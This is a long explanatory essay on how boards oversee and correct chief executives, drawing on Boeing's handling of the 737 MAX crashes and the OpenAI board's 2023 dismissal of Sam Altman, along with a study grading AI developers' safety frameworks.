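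The fullest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025. They graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage score, the passages that supported it, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

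OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on board-level oversight. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 10% or less. A better score might change little at Meta and xAI, because their founders could replace directors who used the powers a framework gave them.

The overall scores were low and in a different order. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. Governance had the most room for improvement, since such a company would have scored 75% there, while the median was 20%. Developers could therefore score much higher by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

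In the study, Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments, which they acknowledge companies may not keep. They checked mainly whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. OpenAI's 90% means that its framework describes the board's role well, but it is not evidence that the committee reads the test results carefully or would refuse a launch. Anthropic's 25% likewise does not measure the independence of its directors, most of whom the trust appoints.

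Precise written commitments still matter, because vague ones are hard to enforce. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. If managers have promised only to consider a pause, they can consider it briefly and carry on, and a director can't show that they have broken a rule. Several developers also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow without violating their own frameworks.

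### What an unused veto proves

OpenAI's committee has never publicly overruled management, so sceptics can argue that its veto does not prove it is independent. Companies can easily grant powers that they do not expect anyone to use. If the committee approved every launch after a short presentation, its public record would look the same as it does now.

Defenders of the committee can reply that an effective veto is rarely used, because managers who know that the directors would refuse a dangerous launch have no reason to propose it. They finish the tests first, limit access or withdraw the model themselves, and the public sees only careful management. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example of this.

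Two years without a public veto are hardly evidence of whether a committee has influence over management. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an influential committee would still have to overrule management publicly in one year out of ten, while a passive committee never would. The chance of two years without a public veto is then 81% with the influential committee and 100% with the passive one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still put the chance that the committee has influence at about 45%.

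The reply also assumes that managers believe the committee would refuse, and that the committee would know enough to do so. In the friendly-boards model, a strict board never overrules the chief executive because he has stopped telling it anything useful. From outside, an ill-informed committee looks the same as one whose wishes managers anticipate. Management might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or regulators, or Jain and her colleagues might have shelved it even without a committee.

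Changes to proposals would be better evidence. The committee could keep management's original plan for each release, the members' questions, and the plan management carried out. If ten plans in a row went through unaltered, the committee would probably be having little effect, unless managers had become very good at predicting what it wanted. If several launches came later or with tighter limits after its questions, it would be using its power without a formal veto. Outsiders can't see such records, but California's attorney general could ask about them when his office meets the Foundation's directors.

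## Supporting and correcting a chief executive first

If directors block a launch because the chief executive told them something untrue, they must also decide what to do about him. Suppose the invented company's board has held the model back after his false report about the tests, and now wants to correct him first. To do that, the directors must do more than tell him they are unhappy.

### A procedure for correction

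The directors should first agree in private on what went wrong, as Hoffman's yellow light also requires. They may need a few days and an outside lawyer who does not work for the chief executive. If two directors think he was careless with one report and two others think he habitually misleads them, he will hear two different messages and can choose the milder one.

The directors should then put the problem in writing. A one-page letter can set out what the chief executive told them, what was true and how they found out. The law firm Weil Gotshal advises boards to document their safety oversight in a form they can show to shareholders who demand the company's records (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The letter could leak or help someone sue the company, so it should contain only facts.

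The next step is to set conditions, which the directors must be able to check without asking the chief executive. For example, they can check whether the head of safety's original report reached them ten days before a launch, but not whether the chief executive "communicates better".

The right help for a chief executive depends on the cause of the problem. A coach suits someone who has never answered to a board, and a stronger deputy suits someone with too much to do. A separate chair can take over the board's agenda and call meetings without the chief executive. Hoffman told Gil that he tests prospective directors by asking whether the chief executive would want to spend an hour or two a week with them on the hardest problems. This is also a sensible test for a coach. But the coach should not report to the board on what the chief executive says, because the chief executive would stop admitting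 to mistakes.

While the board is correcting a chief executive, it should take back the powers he could misuse in the same way again. If he gave a false report about a safety review, the board should take back his power to approve releases, but not his power to hire a head of sales. The staff who carry out launches have to know about the limit, or they will follow his orders as before.

Finally, the directors should set an end date and vote in advance on what will happen if the chief executive does not meet the conditions. They also need someone who could run the company for a few months, because otherwise he may assume they would never replace him.

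### Sample conditions after a false report

Suppose the outside lawyer finds that the chief executive repeated a deputy's summary without opening the test report. He did not know the summary was wrong, but he had told the board he had checked. The directors might give him 90 days on these terms.

| Condition | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| He sends every director a written correction that lists the unfinished tests and explains the error | By day 3 | The head of safety and the outside lawyer |
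| The head of safety sends her full reports to the safety committee and to him at the same time | From day 3, permanently | The committee's chair |
| He attaches the signed record whenever he tells the board that a test or review is finished | From day 3 | Internal audit |
| Nobody releases a model or restarts a paused training run without the committee's approval | Until day 90 | The head of safety and the engineers who run launches |
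| Nobody who gave the board information loses a job, pay or duties without the committee's consent | For one year | The committee, from staff records and private interviews |
| He appoints a deputy for product launches from a list that the board has approved | By day 45 | The board's chair |

Internal audit should check every statement the chief executive makes about safety, not just a sample. If he made twelve statements and one was false, auditors who checked four at random would miss it two times out of three.

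On day 90, the auditors report to the independent directors alone. If the chief executive has met the conditions, he gets back his power over releases. If he is late with something harmless, such as the deputy's appointment, a majority of the independent directors can grant one 30-day extension. If he makes another seriously false statement about safety, or punishes someone for talking to the board, the directors meet within two days to decide whether to dismiss him.

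The chief executive could object that these terms make him look untrustworthy and slow the company down, which is Hoffman's complaint about boards that leave a chief executive under suspicion. The terms cover only safety and end on a known date, which partly addresses this objection. If he refuses them, the directors will have to decide sooner whether to keep him.

### Boeing between the two crashes

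Boeing's directors supported their chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, for almost fourteen months after the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people. Most of the evidence about the board's part comes from a shareholders' lawsuit in Delaware. The judge's opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), takes its facts from the shareholders' complaint, as Strine's did in the Blue Bell case. The shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 company documents, so the dates and quotations are fairly reliable, but the directors never answered the allegations at a trial.

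The 737 MAX was an older aircraft design with larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a false reading could make it force the nose down repeatedly. When the board approved the plane in 2011, directors asked about engine options, schedules and contract penalties. According to three people at the meeting, nobody asked whether the larger engines affected safety. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and complaints to the company's internal safety review board went no higher than middle managers.

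On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Muilenburg, who was also Boeing's chairman, first wrote to the directors about the crash a week later. In a half-page email, he called the fleet safe and did not mention the MCAS software. On 12 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the software. Arthur Collins, a director, forwarded Muilenburg a news summary and said he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. David Calhoun, the lead director, also advised him to contact the board. Muilenburg then told the directors that the article was "categorically false" and blamed the Lion Air crew.

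The board's first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional, and nobody kept minutes. Muilenburg's notes for the call explained MCAS and a planned software change, so directors who joined may have heard about both. The board met for two days in December and allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. Zurn found no evidence that any director asked for more written information about MCAS, the sensor or the plane's certification.

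On 25 February 2019, the board decided to delay any investigation of its own until regulators had finished theirs, unless it found reason to start earlier. Thirteen days later, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Muilenburg told the directors that foreign regulators were grounding the plane because of "public/political pressure". The board did not discuss grounding it until after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had done so on 13 March.

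### Boeing's partial correction

Two days after the grounding, Collins proposed that the board spend a whole meeting on quality. At the medical device company Medtronic, he had begun every board meeting with product safety before turning to finance. He wrote that the board had not lost confidence in management and should avoid suggesting that it had. Calhoun forwarded Collins's messages to Muilenburg, who therefore learned of a director's concerns before the board had agreed on them. Muilenburg replied that he had already added safety data to his reports to the board, but the data he added that month covered staff injuries and lost workdays rather than the aircraft.

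The directors did more to correct the company's reporting. In April they set up a temporary committee on aircraft safety and spent over two hours of that month's board meeting on the 737 MAX. One director was the only board member at more than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions. Even so, the committee's work led to a permanent safety committee in August, and by October employees' safety complaints could reach the board.

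They were slower to act on Muilenburg himself. In October 2019, seven months after the second crash, they replaced him as chairman with Calhoun but kept him as chief executive. Boeing (2019) said this would let him focus on running the company while it returned the 737 MAX to service. AP's *Boeing names new board chairman in setback to CEO* quotes Calhoun saying the board had "full confidence in Dennis as CEO". On 5 November, Calhoun told CNBC that Muilenburg had "done everything right". According to The Columbian, he argued that Muilenburg had not created the problem and had led the work to fix MCAS.

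IndustryWeek's *Boeing Chairman Says CEO to Forgo Bonus as 737 Max Fallout Grows* reports that Muilenburg offered to give up his 2019 bonus, and would take no new shares for at least a year, until the whole fleet was flying again. Calhoun indicated that the board would judge Muilenburg on getting the planes back in the air. That result was easy to verify, but it did not measure whether he was honest with regulators and directors. The share condition also gave him a financial reason to hurry the fleet's return.

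There was already evidence of a problem with candour. In early 2019, Muilenburg and Boeing's general counsel knew of messages in which the company's chief technical pilot wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave the messages to prosecutors in February but not to the FAA until October. It is unclear when the outside directors learned of them.

On 22 December, less than seven weeks after Calhoun had said Muilenburg had done everything right, the board voted to replace Muilenburg with Calhoun. By then the FAA had reprimanded Muilenburg and the New York Times had reported on his failings. Boeing (2019) announced on 23 December that Muilenburg had resigned, and that the company needed new leadership to restore confidence and repair its relationships with regulators. Muilenburg kept unvested share awards worth about $38.6m.

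### What earlier action could have changed

The directors might have prevented the second crash by acting independently sooner. They first needed to ask for the company's own estimate of the risk. They did not have to start by dismissing Muilenburg, because a successor who received the same reports might well have repeated the same assurances.

Soon after the first crash, the FAA calculated that the existing fleet would suffer an average of one fatal MCAS crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. The second crash came 132 days after the first. If the risk was constant, the chance of another crash in that time was between 11% and 17%. The real figure could have been higher because the fleet was growing, or lower because Boeing had sent airlines new instructions for pilots. A director who knew this estimate would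 have struggled to justify waiting an unknown length of time for the regulators to finish.

With that information, the board could have told management to recommend grounding the fleet, or to explain MCAS to every airline and offer simulator training until the new software was ready. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the planes shortly after the first crash.

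The FAA had made the same calculation and still let the planes fly, which is the main reason to doubt that the directors would have acted differently. The agency defended that decision until the day before it grounded the planes. Directors with little engineering expertise might have followed the regulator even if they had seen the estimate. They would have needed an outside engineer to explain it.

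### The court ruling and the settlement

In September 2021, Zurn allowed the shareholders' main claim against the directors to proceed. She held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure under the oversight duty. They alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring aircraft safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash.

The shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were falling short. Zurn relied partly on Collins's emails about what a board should do. She also pointed to newspaper interviews in which Calhoun falsely claimed that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. When directors try to correct problems in writing but do so late, what they wrote can therefore become evidence against them. Boeing's board would have been in a stronger position if Collins had sent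 his emails before the first crash.

Zurn dismissed the claim over Muilenburg's departure. She thought the directors could reasonably have let him leave quietly with his shares to spare Boeing more damage.

The two sides settled that November for $237.5m. OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reports that the directors' insurers would pay the money to Boeing, minus fees and expenses, and the directors would pay nothing. The sum was about 1% of the $22.5bn in losses that Boeing estimated in 2020. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with a background in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsman's office for at least five years. According to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, the company had to keep the chair and chief executive separate and have its chief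 safety officer report to the board's safety committee. Zurn approved the settlement in February 2022.

The new reporting system protected the directors in court, but it did not prevent another accident. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug failed on an Alaska Airlines flight, and shareholders sued again. Zurn dismissed that case in August 2026. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represented Boeing, explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the board had received detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, along with management's responses. Less than three months after the accident, Boeing (2024) announced that Calhoun would step down as chief executive at the end of 2024.

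### What OpenAI's directors tried before autumn 2023

Toner said in her May 2024 interview that OpenAI's board had been trying to improve its procedures before autumn 2023, because the problems with Altman were long-standing. She mentioned no written conditions, outside checks or deadline, so the directors may have asked him to keep them better informed without agreeing on how they would know if he had. It was also hard for them to insist, because after that year's departures they needed an employee's vote to limit his powers against his wishes.

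Accounts differ on whether the board could have corrected Altman. Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told the board they could not trust him, had no way to give him feedback and did not expect him to change. She added that the executives had since tried to play down what they said. Taylor and Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, replied in the Economist that they had found him forthcoming. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chief executive just dismissed by one board has good reason to be open with the next.

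Accounts of Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, also conflict. Toner said the firm had dismissed him. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied this and said Altman had agreed to leave after hearing that he could not run both Y Combinator and OpenAI. If Graham is right, Altman complied when someone with power over him set a clear condition, though choosing between two jobs is much simpler than changing how one reports to a board.

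The public evidence therefore does not show that correction failed at OpenAI, because the directors seem to have tried at most part of it. But by that autumn, Toner and her colleagues believed Altman was lying to directors, and they gave him no final warning because they expected him to fight back.

### When correction suits

Correction works best when the chief executive failed to tell the board the truth only because he did not know it, or did not know that the board needed it. Someone who has only run a small research group may not realise that directors expect to hear about a postponed test. An overloaded chief executive may pass on summaries he has not read. It is a good sign if he reports an honest mistake before the directors find it.

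Giving a chief executive 90 days to meet the board's conditions does not work well if the chief executive is deceiving the board. He or she can meet each condition as written, hide the next problem where the directors are not checking, and use the 90 days to win over staff and investors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a replacement has a 50% chance of being a good chief executive, which is roughly Hoffman's most optimistic estimate. If the board has a 40% chance of correcting the current chief executive and can still replace him afterwards, trying correction first raises its chance of ending up with a good one to 70%. But suppose he is deceiving the directors, so that correction has only a 10% chance of success, and he uses the time to make his removal much harder. If a later attempt to replace him then has a 10% chance of producing a good chief executive, the board's overall chance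 is 19%, compared with 50% if it had replaced him at once.

Correction is also unsuitable when serious harm could come before the deadline, even if the chief executive is completely honest. At Boeing, the danger continued as long as the planes flew, so a plan to review Muilenburg's performance in a few months would have been too slow on its own. A board can sometimes solve this by stopping the dangerous activity first and correcting the chief executive while it is stopped. The sample conditions give the committee control over releases and restarts for this purpose. That control would not help if the danger came from a training run still in progress or from a model customers were already using.

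Directors seldom know at first whether a chief executive's false statement was a mistake or a lie. They can ask who gained from it, whether the chief executive had seen the correct information, and whether he told his staff the same thing. If the answers are mixed, directors should choose conditions that would work even if he were dishonest, which is why none of the checks in the table relies on his word.

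### Signs that correction is failing

The most common warning sign is an assurance without supporting documents. Muilenburg repeatedly told Boeing's board that the 737 MAX was safe, but the shareholders found no evidence that he gave the directors the company's own estimate of the crash risk. A director who receives such an assurance should ask for the underlying report that day. A short delay may be innocent, but a director who receives only a summary has reason to get the full report directly from whoever wrote it.

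Repeated delays are another sign. One missed date proves little, because safety work often takes longer than planned. The directors should keep the original timetable and record the explanation for each change. If the deputy's appointment slips from day 45 to day 60 and then to day 80, with a different reason each time, the chief executive may be waiting for the board to lose interest.

The most serious sign is that the chief executive tells different directors different things. Toner accused Altman of doing this when he wanted her off OpenAI's board. Chief executives often speak to directors one at a time, so the directors may not notice unless they compare notes. During the 90 days, they can meet without the chief executive every two weeks, and each can read out what he told her about the tests, the staff and the other directors. If the versions conflict, the chair should put them to him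 in writing and ask him to answer to the whole board. If he can't reconcile them, the directors should bring forward the decision planned for day 90.

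## Deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive

By day 90, or sooner if his accounts conflict, the directors of the invented company must decide whether to keep their chief executive. They could dismiss him because he made a dangerous decision, because he has repeatedly shown poor judgment, or because they no longer believe what he tells them. Each ground needs different evidence, and directors who don't separate them may gather some evidence for all three but not enough for any.

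### Dangerous decisions, poor judgment and lost trust

A dangerous decision is the easiest ground for dismissal to explain to staff and the public. If the chief executive released a model before its misuse tests were finished, the directors can cite the launch date and the list of unfinished tests. But one bad decision seldom justifies dismissal, because the board can usually block or reverse it without removing the person who made it. Dismissal becomes reasonable if the chief executive releases the model after the board has voted to hold it back, or would do the same again and the directors could not prevent it in time.

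A chief executive's poor judgment is harder to prove, because each decision may have been defensible when he made it. Suppose he approved eight launches despite the head of safety's objections, and three later needed urgent repairs. That is weak evidence of poor judgment if a careful chief executive would have had to repair two. The directors also need a reason to think that a successor would do better.

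When directors lose trust in a chief executive, their complaint is about what he reports to them rather than what he decides. He may have been right about every launch so far, but the directors could not have known if he had been wrong.

### Why lost trust can be enough

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one new model in ten is dangerous. An honest chief executive reports clean tests for 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones, because tests miss some dangers. After a clean report from him, the directors can lower their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If the chief executive would report clean tests whatever the results, their estimate should stay at 10%, because they have learned nothing from the report. A board that has to rely on such reports cannot oversee safety, even if no model has yet done harm.

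The directors' legal position also gets worse, because directors who have concluded that management's reports are false can hardly claim to rely on them in good faith.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, defended a similar principle at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was judging assumed facts, and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 working for Musk's side. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, but understanding why a board must be able to believe its chief executive requires no technical knowledge.

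Opponents of allowing dismissal for loss of trust worry that a director who dislikes the chief executive's strategy can always say that she has lost trust in him, which he can't disprove. The remedy is to make her write down which of his statements were false, what was true, and how she knows that he knew they were false. If she can't name several false statements, she probably has a different complaint.

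A stronger objection is that the board should get better information instead of replacing the chief executive. Internal auditors, outside evaluators and a head of safety who reports to the directors would make the board less dependent on his word. This is the right answer for a chief executive who is careless or badly organised. It works less well against one who deliberately misleads the board, because he still chooses most of the staff the directors would have to ask, and the checks cover only the questions somebody thought of.

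Trust can also break down because of the board. Suspicious directors may mistake ordinary errors for lies, and Taylor and Summers later found Altman forthcoming when earlier directors had not. Directors who think they can no longer trust the chief executive should therefore have someone outside the dispute test their evidence before they act on it.

### The evidence on Altman in autumn 2023

The case against Altman began with Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. Toner testified at trial that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding his concerns (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever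 said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures of early 2023 produced that majority.

After Sutskever spoke to the three outside directors, they asked him for supporting material. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other, and wrote a separate memo about Brockman. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 put the whole file at about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photos, and reported that it accused Altman of misleading executives and the board, particularly about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the magazine also drew on memos by Amodei,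 who had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

Most of the examples from Sutskever's memo that lawyers raised in his deposition concerned management. He wrote that Altman had told him and Pachocki, then the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would run. He also wrote that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman dismissed. He described "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she had criticised Altman. In the clearest safety example, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of sending GPT-4 Turbo to an internal safety board.

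Murati supported the general charge under oath. She was concerned that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She testified that he had sometimes deceived her. McCauley said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and blamed his behaviour for repeated crises. She had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty.

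In her 2024 interview, Toner said the two executives who complained to the board in October 2023 had brought screenshots and accused Altman of lying, manipulation and "psychological abuse". She did not name them. If they were Sutskever and Murati, their complaints and the memo were largely the same evidence, and the directors should not have counted it twice.

The memo has a serious weakness. Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He based his claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour on Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He did not speak to Kwon either. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also testified that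 he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and that he had only secondhand knowledge of whether Altman supported or opposed sending it there.

Sutskever had motives both to criticize Altman and to protect OpenAI. Press reports said that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, which gave him a grievance, and Sutskever now runs a competing company. But he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he would lose a lot of money if his testimony damaged the company. Toner and McCauley's testimony is also useful because they had dealt with Altman directly for years and their beliefs did not depend entirely on the memo.

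### Alternatives, secrecy and the vote

The outside directors could have checked the evidence first. The memo suggested people to talk to, including the research executive Bob McGrew. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up and recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people it named. An outside lawyer might have spoken to five or six of them in a week and either confirmed the main examples or removed the weak ones.

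They could also have put the allegations to Altman, or waited. Waiting was risky because further changes to the board could have ended their majority. Sutskever had once told Altman that he supported removing Toner, and he thought her paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate". If she had been removed, the other three could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman, but a replacement friendly to Altman would have produced a tie.

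Secrecy ruled out most of these alternatives. Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner gave a similar reason in her 2024 interview, and said the directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers. Their fear was reasonable, since Altman had already tried to remove one of them. But secrecy also kept them from hearing his side and learning how the staff would react.

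The three outside directors and Sutskever, the smallest possible majority on the six-member board, voted to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay on as president. OpenAI's bylaws reportedly let a majority remove a director in writing, without a meeting or warning. On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it.

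### Altman's account

Altman rejects the directors' explanation. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that under cross-examination he blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, which also reported that he criticised how the directors handled his removal.

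Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman on his honesty. DW reported that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. As Musk's lawyer, Molo had every reason to choose the most damaging testimony. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman described himself as honest and trustworthy.

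Both sides accept that trust had broken down, but Altman disputes that he caused it by lying. Even if he is right, the directors could not rely on reports that repeatedly left them with a false picture. In that case, though, the misunderstandings were honest, which would have been a reason to try written reports and outside checks first, and the case for dismissing him without warning would have been much weaker.

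Nobody in a position to know has identified a particular safety dispute as the cause of Altman's dismissal. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive that weekend, denied that a specific disagreement over safety caused it, and the later law firm review reached a similar conclusion. The board's decision rested on years of behaviour, so it did not need a trigger such as Q*, a research project that some press reports at the time linked to the dismissal.

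The dismissal was still relevant to safety. McCauley testified that the directors doubted their oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". They worried about facing later decisions with a chief executive whose reports they did not believe. Because their concern was about those later decisions, nobody can credit them with stopping a dangerous model or fairly accuse them of panicking over one.

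### An illustrative calculation

Even directors with good grounds for dismissing a chief executive have to consider whether the dismissal will last. In an example with invented numbers, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1.0% under the present chief executive and would be 0.6% under a successor. If the board dismisses him but he returns, a more compliant board replaces it and the risk rises to 1.3%.

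The attempt lowers the risk by 0.4 points if the dismissal holds and raises it by 0.3 points if it does not. If the chance that it holds is *s*, the attempt lowers the expected risk when 0.4*s* is greater than 0.3(1 − *s*), so the directors should act if *s* is above about 43%.

| Chance that the dismissal holds | Expected yearly risk if the board acts | Change from 1.0% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
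| 30% | 1.09% | Up 0.09 points | Keep him for now |
| 60% | 0.88% | Down 0.12 points | Dismiss him |

The directors in both rows have the same view of the chief executive and differ only on whether they can make his dismissal last. Preparation can therefore matter more than further evidence against him. If three months of preparation would raise the chance of a lasting dismissal from 30% to 60%, the board should wait, because the delay would lose only a quarter of the first year's benefit. This doesn't hold if the board might lose its majority in the meantime or the chief executive is about to do something it can't block.

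The result depends heavily on the successor. If the risk under the successor would be 0.9% instead of 0.6%, the dismissal needs a 75% chance of holding. If the successor would be no safer than the present chief executive, dismissal would not reduce the risk even if it were certain to hold. Directors may know the faults of a chief executive they have watched for years much better than those of a candidate they have only interviewed.

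The example also leaves out harm to the company. Suppose the upheaval drives safety researchers to a less careful rival and adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, whether or not the dismissal holds. The chance of success needed to justify dismissal then rises to about 57%. Comparing dismissal only with doing nothing may also overstate the case for it. If the board could reduce the risk to 0.8% by taking over release decisions and keeping the chief executive, dismissal would be better only if its chance of success were above about 71%.

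Effects on other companies are harder to quantify. If a dismissal fails, directors elsewhere may conclude that they will lose their seats if they oppose a popular chief executive. If it succeeds, other chief executives might become more candid with their boards, or more careful to fill them with friends.

OpenAI's directors seem to have overestimated their chances of success. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, but almost all of them soon threatened to leave. Altman testified that he would return only if the old board left and the new one "would work with me", which gives some support to the assumption that a failed dismissal leads to a more compliant board. But the later appointments of Kolter and Christiano suggest that this effect need not be permanent.

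### Judgments on the decision

Toner has continued to defend the dismissal, arguing that a nonprofit board that existed to put the mission ahead of profit could not do so while the chief executive withheld information and misled it. Because her claim is about the board's role, the failure of the dismissal does not refute it. Even if she is right, the directors may have chosen the wrong moment or prepared too little.

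Sutskever changed his mind within days. He publicly regretted his part in the board's actions, signed the employees' letter and supported Altman's return. His deposition suggests that he did so because OpenAI's executives had told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and he was certain that its destruction would not serve the mission. Yet he has not withdrawn the substance of his memo. In May 2026 he told the court that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AI. He therefore seems to regret the consequences of the dismissal more than the reasons for it. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, although he had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year.

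Some outside commentators also thought the directors had a case but handled it badly. Mowshowitz argued in November 2023 that the directors had legitimate reasons but failed to explain them. Wade and Bach supported the directors on the condition that the directors had acted for the sake of the mission.

Others think the directors should not have dismissed Altman at all. Fried and Reiter see the episode as evidence against independent boards, and most of OpenAI's employees opposed the decision at the time. The employees knew Altman and the company far better than any commentator, but many of them also stood to profit from a share sale that the crisis threatened.

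One can accept lost trust as a ground for dismissal and still agree with the critics. The directors confided in very few people, so they could not test a file that came mostly from one executive's screenshots, and they misjudged the people whose support they would need. Their defenders have to show that a few more weeks of checking would have given Altman time to stop them. That is plausible, given his earlier attempt to remove Toner, but nobody can now establish it.

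## Carrying out a dismissal and what follows it

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Its secrecy kept him from stopping the dismissal, but also left employees, investors and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, with little or no warning. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

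### Friday: the dismissal

Around noon California time, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and would announce it shortly, and Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Altman had at most ten minutes' notice. Sutskever told Brockman separately, and the board announced the firing publicly within about an hour.

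The board could have suspended Altman while an outside lawyer examined its evidence, instead of dismissing him at once. A suspension would have been easier to defend to the staff because the directors would not yet have needed proof. They could also have lifted it without having to resign. Like dismissal, it would have left him free to campaign against them.

The board accused Altman of a lack of candour in its announcement but gave no example. Employees were then told in an internal memo, obtained by Axios, that the decision was not a response to malfeasance, which ruled out the most obvious explanation without giving another. The directors could not easily explain further that day because their evidence was unchecked and much of it came from Murati. Publishing it would have exposed her and given Altman errors to attack.

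The board made Murati interim chief executive. She had complained about Altman's management, so the directors may have assumed she would support his removal. Brockman, whom they had hoped to keep, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, including Pachocki, left with him. At a staff meeting that day, Sutskever defended the decision and denied it was a hostile takeover.

### The weekend: two interim chief executives

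By Saturday the investors were pushing for Altman's return. Press reports named Microsoft, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Thrive Capital, which was about to buy shares from OpenAI's employees. None of them had a vote on the board. Altman had gone home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to a New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, and Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, helped him. Altman said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

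On the Saturday after the dismissal, The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had then missed the deadline for completing the deal. The report gave every undecided employee a reason not to side with the board, since Altman might be back at work on Monday. The directors could have refused to negotiate, or hired an outside investigator and asked everyone to wait for the result. In a tense call after the dismissal, they pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call told the New Yorker that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall saying this.

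On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office for talks mediated by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Murati and two other executives, Kwon and Lightcap, were pressing for a new board. Murati also intended to rehire both men. The directors replaced her that day with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch.

The directors had reportedly approached two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, who both declined. Amodei refused to discuss a deal that could have merged OpenAI with Anthropic. Boards usually take months to choose a chief executive, but this one had two days, and every candidate could read about the dispute in the news. Shear promised to investigate the dismissal, which suggests that even the chief executive the board had chosen had not seen enough to defend it.

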